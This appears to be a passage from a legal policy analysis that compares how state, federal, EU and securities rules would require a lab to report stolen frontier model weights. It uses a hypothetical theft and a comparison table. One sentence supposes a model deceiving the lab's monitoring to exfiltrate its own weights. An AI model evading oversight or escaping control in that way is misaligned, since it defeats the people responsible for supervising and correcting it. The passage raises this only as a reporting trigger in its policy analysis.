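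Bargaining better explains what is missing. New York's negotiated version dropped the provision on senior staff responsible for compliance and lowered the fines, and SB 1047 lost its perjury clause after comments from industry. But New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, although California allows 15 days, and its registration requirement was an extra burden.

It is also hard to tell whether New York's clause on senior personnel disappeared because a company objected to it or because California's law, the new template, has no such clause. The bargain was largely an agreement to use California's text, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states now require identical frameworks.

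Dated drafts and lobbying letters could settle this. If a letter asked for the removal of the senior staff and the next draft left them out, that would favour bargaining. If the clause disappeared on the day someone pasted in the California text, and no letter mentioned it, copying would be more likely. New York's AI office can add reporting requirements by rule (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, 2026). Agency habit would gain support if the office asked for a certificate like the cybersecurity one.

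To support the regulated-object reading, we would need cases where one agency regulated different objects and named different roles for them. The export rules come close to testing this, and they mostly count against the reading. The Commerce Department has written rules on selling chips and on renting them out, and has proposed one on reporting large training runs. Although these objects are quite different, none of the three rules made a particular officer responsible. The State Department does require an empowered official for military hardware, but the smaller number of companies it deals with probably explains that better than the goods do.

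The named role alone is weak evidence of what a law regulates. The definitions of the events a company must report are better evidence, because legislators seem to have argued over them more.

### Thieves copy a model and nobody gets hurt

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, a large, publicly traded AI lab discovers that intruders have copied the weights of its best model. Nobody has been hurt, and the lab doesn't know who has the copy. Assume, for comparison, that Congress has passed the FRONTIER bill and its reporting system is running.

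| Rules | Must the lab report it? | Deadline | Who would answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | No, unless death or bodily injury results | 15 days if it did | The company, which has no contact on file |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, for the same reason | 72 hours if it did | The company; the filed contact receives questions |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No, for the same reason | 72 hours if it did, to the emergency agency and the attorney general | The company; the filed contact receives questions |
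| FRONTIER bill | Yes | 72 hours: Thursday 4 March | The company; the filed contact receives questions |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if the lab has signed the safety chapter | Normally 5 days: Saturday 6 March | The company or its EU representative; inside, the executive who owns the risk |
| US securities rules | Yes, if the theft is material to investors | Four business days after the lab decides that it is | The company; an authorised officer signs the filing |

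California's definitions, as published by the legal database Counsel Stack, treat the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". New York's law and the Illinois act as passed use the same words. The federal bill lists unauthorised access to the weights, or their modification or removal, without requiring death or injury.

The condition also weakens the states' 24-hour emergency rule. In the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) and in California's version, also available at Counsel Stack, the rule covers only critical safety incidents, and the theft does not count as one until it has hurt someone. If the thieves emailed the lab threatening to use the model against a hospital, the lab would not have to warn anybody. Most labs surely would, but the decision would be theirs.

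If the thieves carried out the threat in June and a patient died, New York's 72-hour reporting period would begin once the lab had good reason to believe that the theft had led to the death. The state would therefore get the report three months too late to help.

The theft might create a duty under state law earlier in two ways. If the model had deceived the lab's monitoring to get its weights out, and this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, the lab would have to report it in all three states even if no one had been injured. And if the lab's published framework promised to tell the authorities about stolen weights, breaking that promise would violate the law in California and New York, though not yet in Illinois.

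New York's act was better at first. The New York State Senate text of the act as the legislature originally passed it listed "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of the weights. A lab would have had to report such an event within 72 hours if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and a senior employee responsible for compliance would have had to make sure the lab filed the report. The amendment removed both the duty to report this theft and the role responsible for the reporting.

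That original wording was probably the best of the three approaches. The injury condition leaves out thefts that matter, while the federal wording would include trivial events, such as an employee opening a weight file without permission. A test of increased risk would cover an outsider copying a frontier model and exclude most internal slips. However, the lab would judge the risk itself, and a lab that wanted to keep quiet could understate it.

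The European Code is voluntary, but it lists the removal of weights as a serious security breach that signatories must report within five days. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a result such as death, serious damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. A lab that hasn't signed the Code could argue that a theft with no such result is not yet a serious incident.

Securities law may be the only American law now in force that requires prompt notice of this theft. Since late 2023, listed companies have had to disclose a material cybersecurity incident on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material, and they must decide without unreasonable delay. If the lab decided on Wednesday 3 March, the form would be due on Tuesday 9 March. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would care about it, and investors in an AI lab would presumably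 care that a stranger has its best model. An authorised officer, often the finance chief or general counsel, signs the form, but the Sarbanes-Oxley certificates do not cover it. The US Attorney General can delay publication if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety, which is quite likely with stolen weights.

New York's AI office might therefore learn of the theft from a notice to shareholders. The list is useful in that situation because an official could look up the lab's contact and call, though the lab would not have to answer.

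The rules handle the same theft differently because they protect different things. The state laws treat stolen weights as a problem once someone gets hurt, the federal bill protects the weights themselves, and the securities rule protects the lab's shareholders. The contact clause doesn't show these differences, since it is almost identical in the Illinois act and the federal bill.
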